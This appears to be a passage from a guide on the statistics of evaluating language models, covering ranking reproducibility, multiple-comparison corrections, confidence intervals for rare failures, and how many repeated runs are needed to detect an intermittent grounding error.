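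Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, resampled the prompts behind a ranking of eight models to see how often each model would keep its place. The bottom two kept their places in 99% and 86% of the samples, the top two in 68%, and the middle four in only 27% to 48%. The ranking was therefore good evidence of which model was worst, but not of which was best. The ranking was based on how consistently models analyzed the structure of a prompt, so these percentages do not apply to grounding.

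Even a large test can fail to separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas compared the published MMLU scores of nine models on 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons, and each of those three was 1.3 points or less. He had only the total scores, so he could not run a paired analysis of the answers, which might have separated more of the models.

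The correction matters because false alarms accumulate. The fifteen systems in RAG-Stress form 105 pairs. If all the systems were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% error rate would still produce about five apparent differences. Testing three edit types separately would raise that to about 16.

### Two failures in 40

A tester may care more about rare failures than about the average score. In EviScope, Gemini answered 2 of the 40 conflict items as if the passages agreed, a failure rate of 5%. The usual formula gives a margin of ±6.8 points, so the interval includes negative failure rates.

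The exact Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 17%. Two or more failures in 40 would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.6%, as would two or fewer if it were 17%. The result is therefore compatible with Gemini missing anywhere from one conflict in 160 to one in six. With 20 failures in 400 items, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 3% to 8%.

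A perfect score on a small set is weak evidence. A model with a true failure rate of 7% has about a 5% chance of passing every item in a 40-item set. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 items with no failures.

### A failure that happens one time in ten

Suppose both ferry documents give the year as 1981, and a model usually replies 1981 but gives its memory answer of 1974 one time in ten. The chance of seeing that failure at least once in *R* runs is 1 − 0.9^*R*:

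| Runs of this variant | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 29 | 95% |

It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Doing this for 200 questions would take 5,800 answers, so it only makes sense for a few questions where an occasional error would be serious, such as the notice period in a lease.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) runs each data-science prompt about 100 times and finds patterns of instability that a single run misses. A hundred runs give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 3% of the time.

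These figures apply to one variant under one wording, and they assume that runs are independent. If the model gives the memory answer only when the edited year is 1834, repeated runs with 1981 will never reveal that failure. Someone looking for any failure should therefore try many different passages before repeating one.

### What one run estimates

If a tester asks 1,000 independent questions once each and the model follows the evidence in 76% of them, the 95% margin of error is

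1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000) = 2.6 points.

This margin already includes chance variation in individual answers, because that variation affected which answers passed. The tester therefore doesn't need a second run to estimate the average follow rate on similar questions and edits with the same wording, scorer and settings.

The run doesn't show whether the model would fail the same questions again. Suppose another model fails 50 of the 1,000. It may always fail those 50, in which case a developer can study the passages and perhaps find what they have in common. Or it may have a 5% chance of failing on every question. Someone who asked it the same question 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer, even if it had passed that question in the test. Repeating the test once would distinguish these extremes, since the model would fail all 50 questions again in the first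 case and only about two or three of them in the second.

One run also can't show how much the result would change with another wording or judge, and neither can more runs with the same wording and judge. More runs would not explain why an answer changed either, as the CUE-R controls illustrate.
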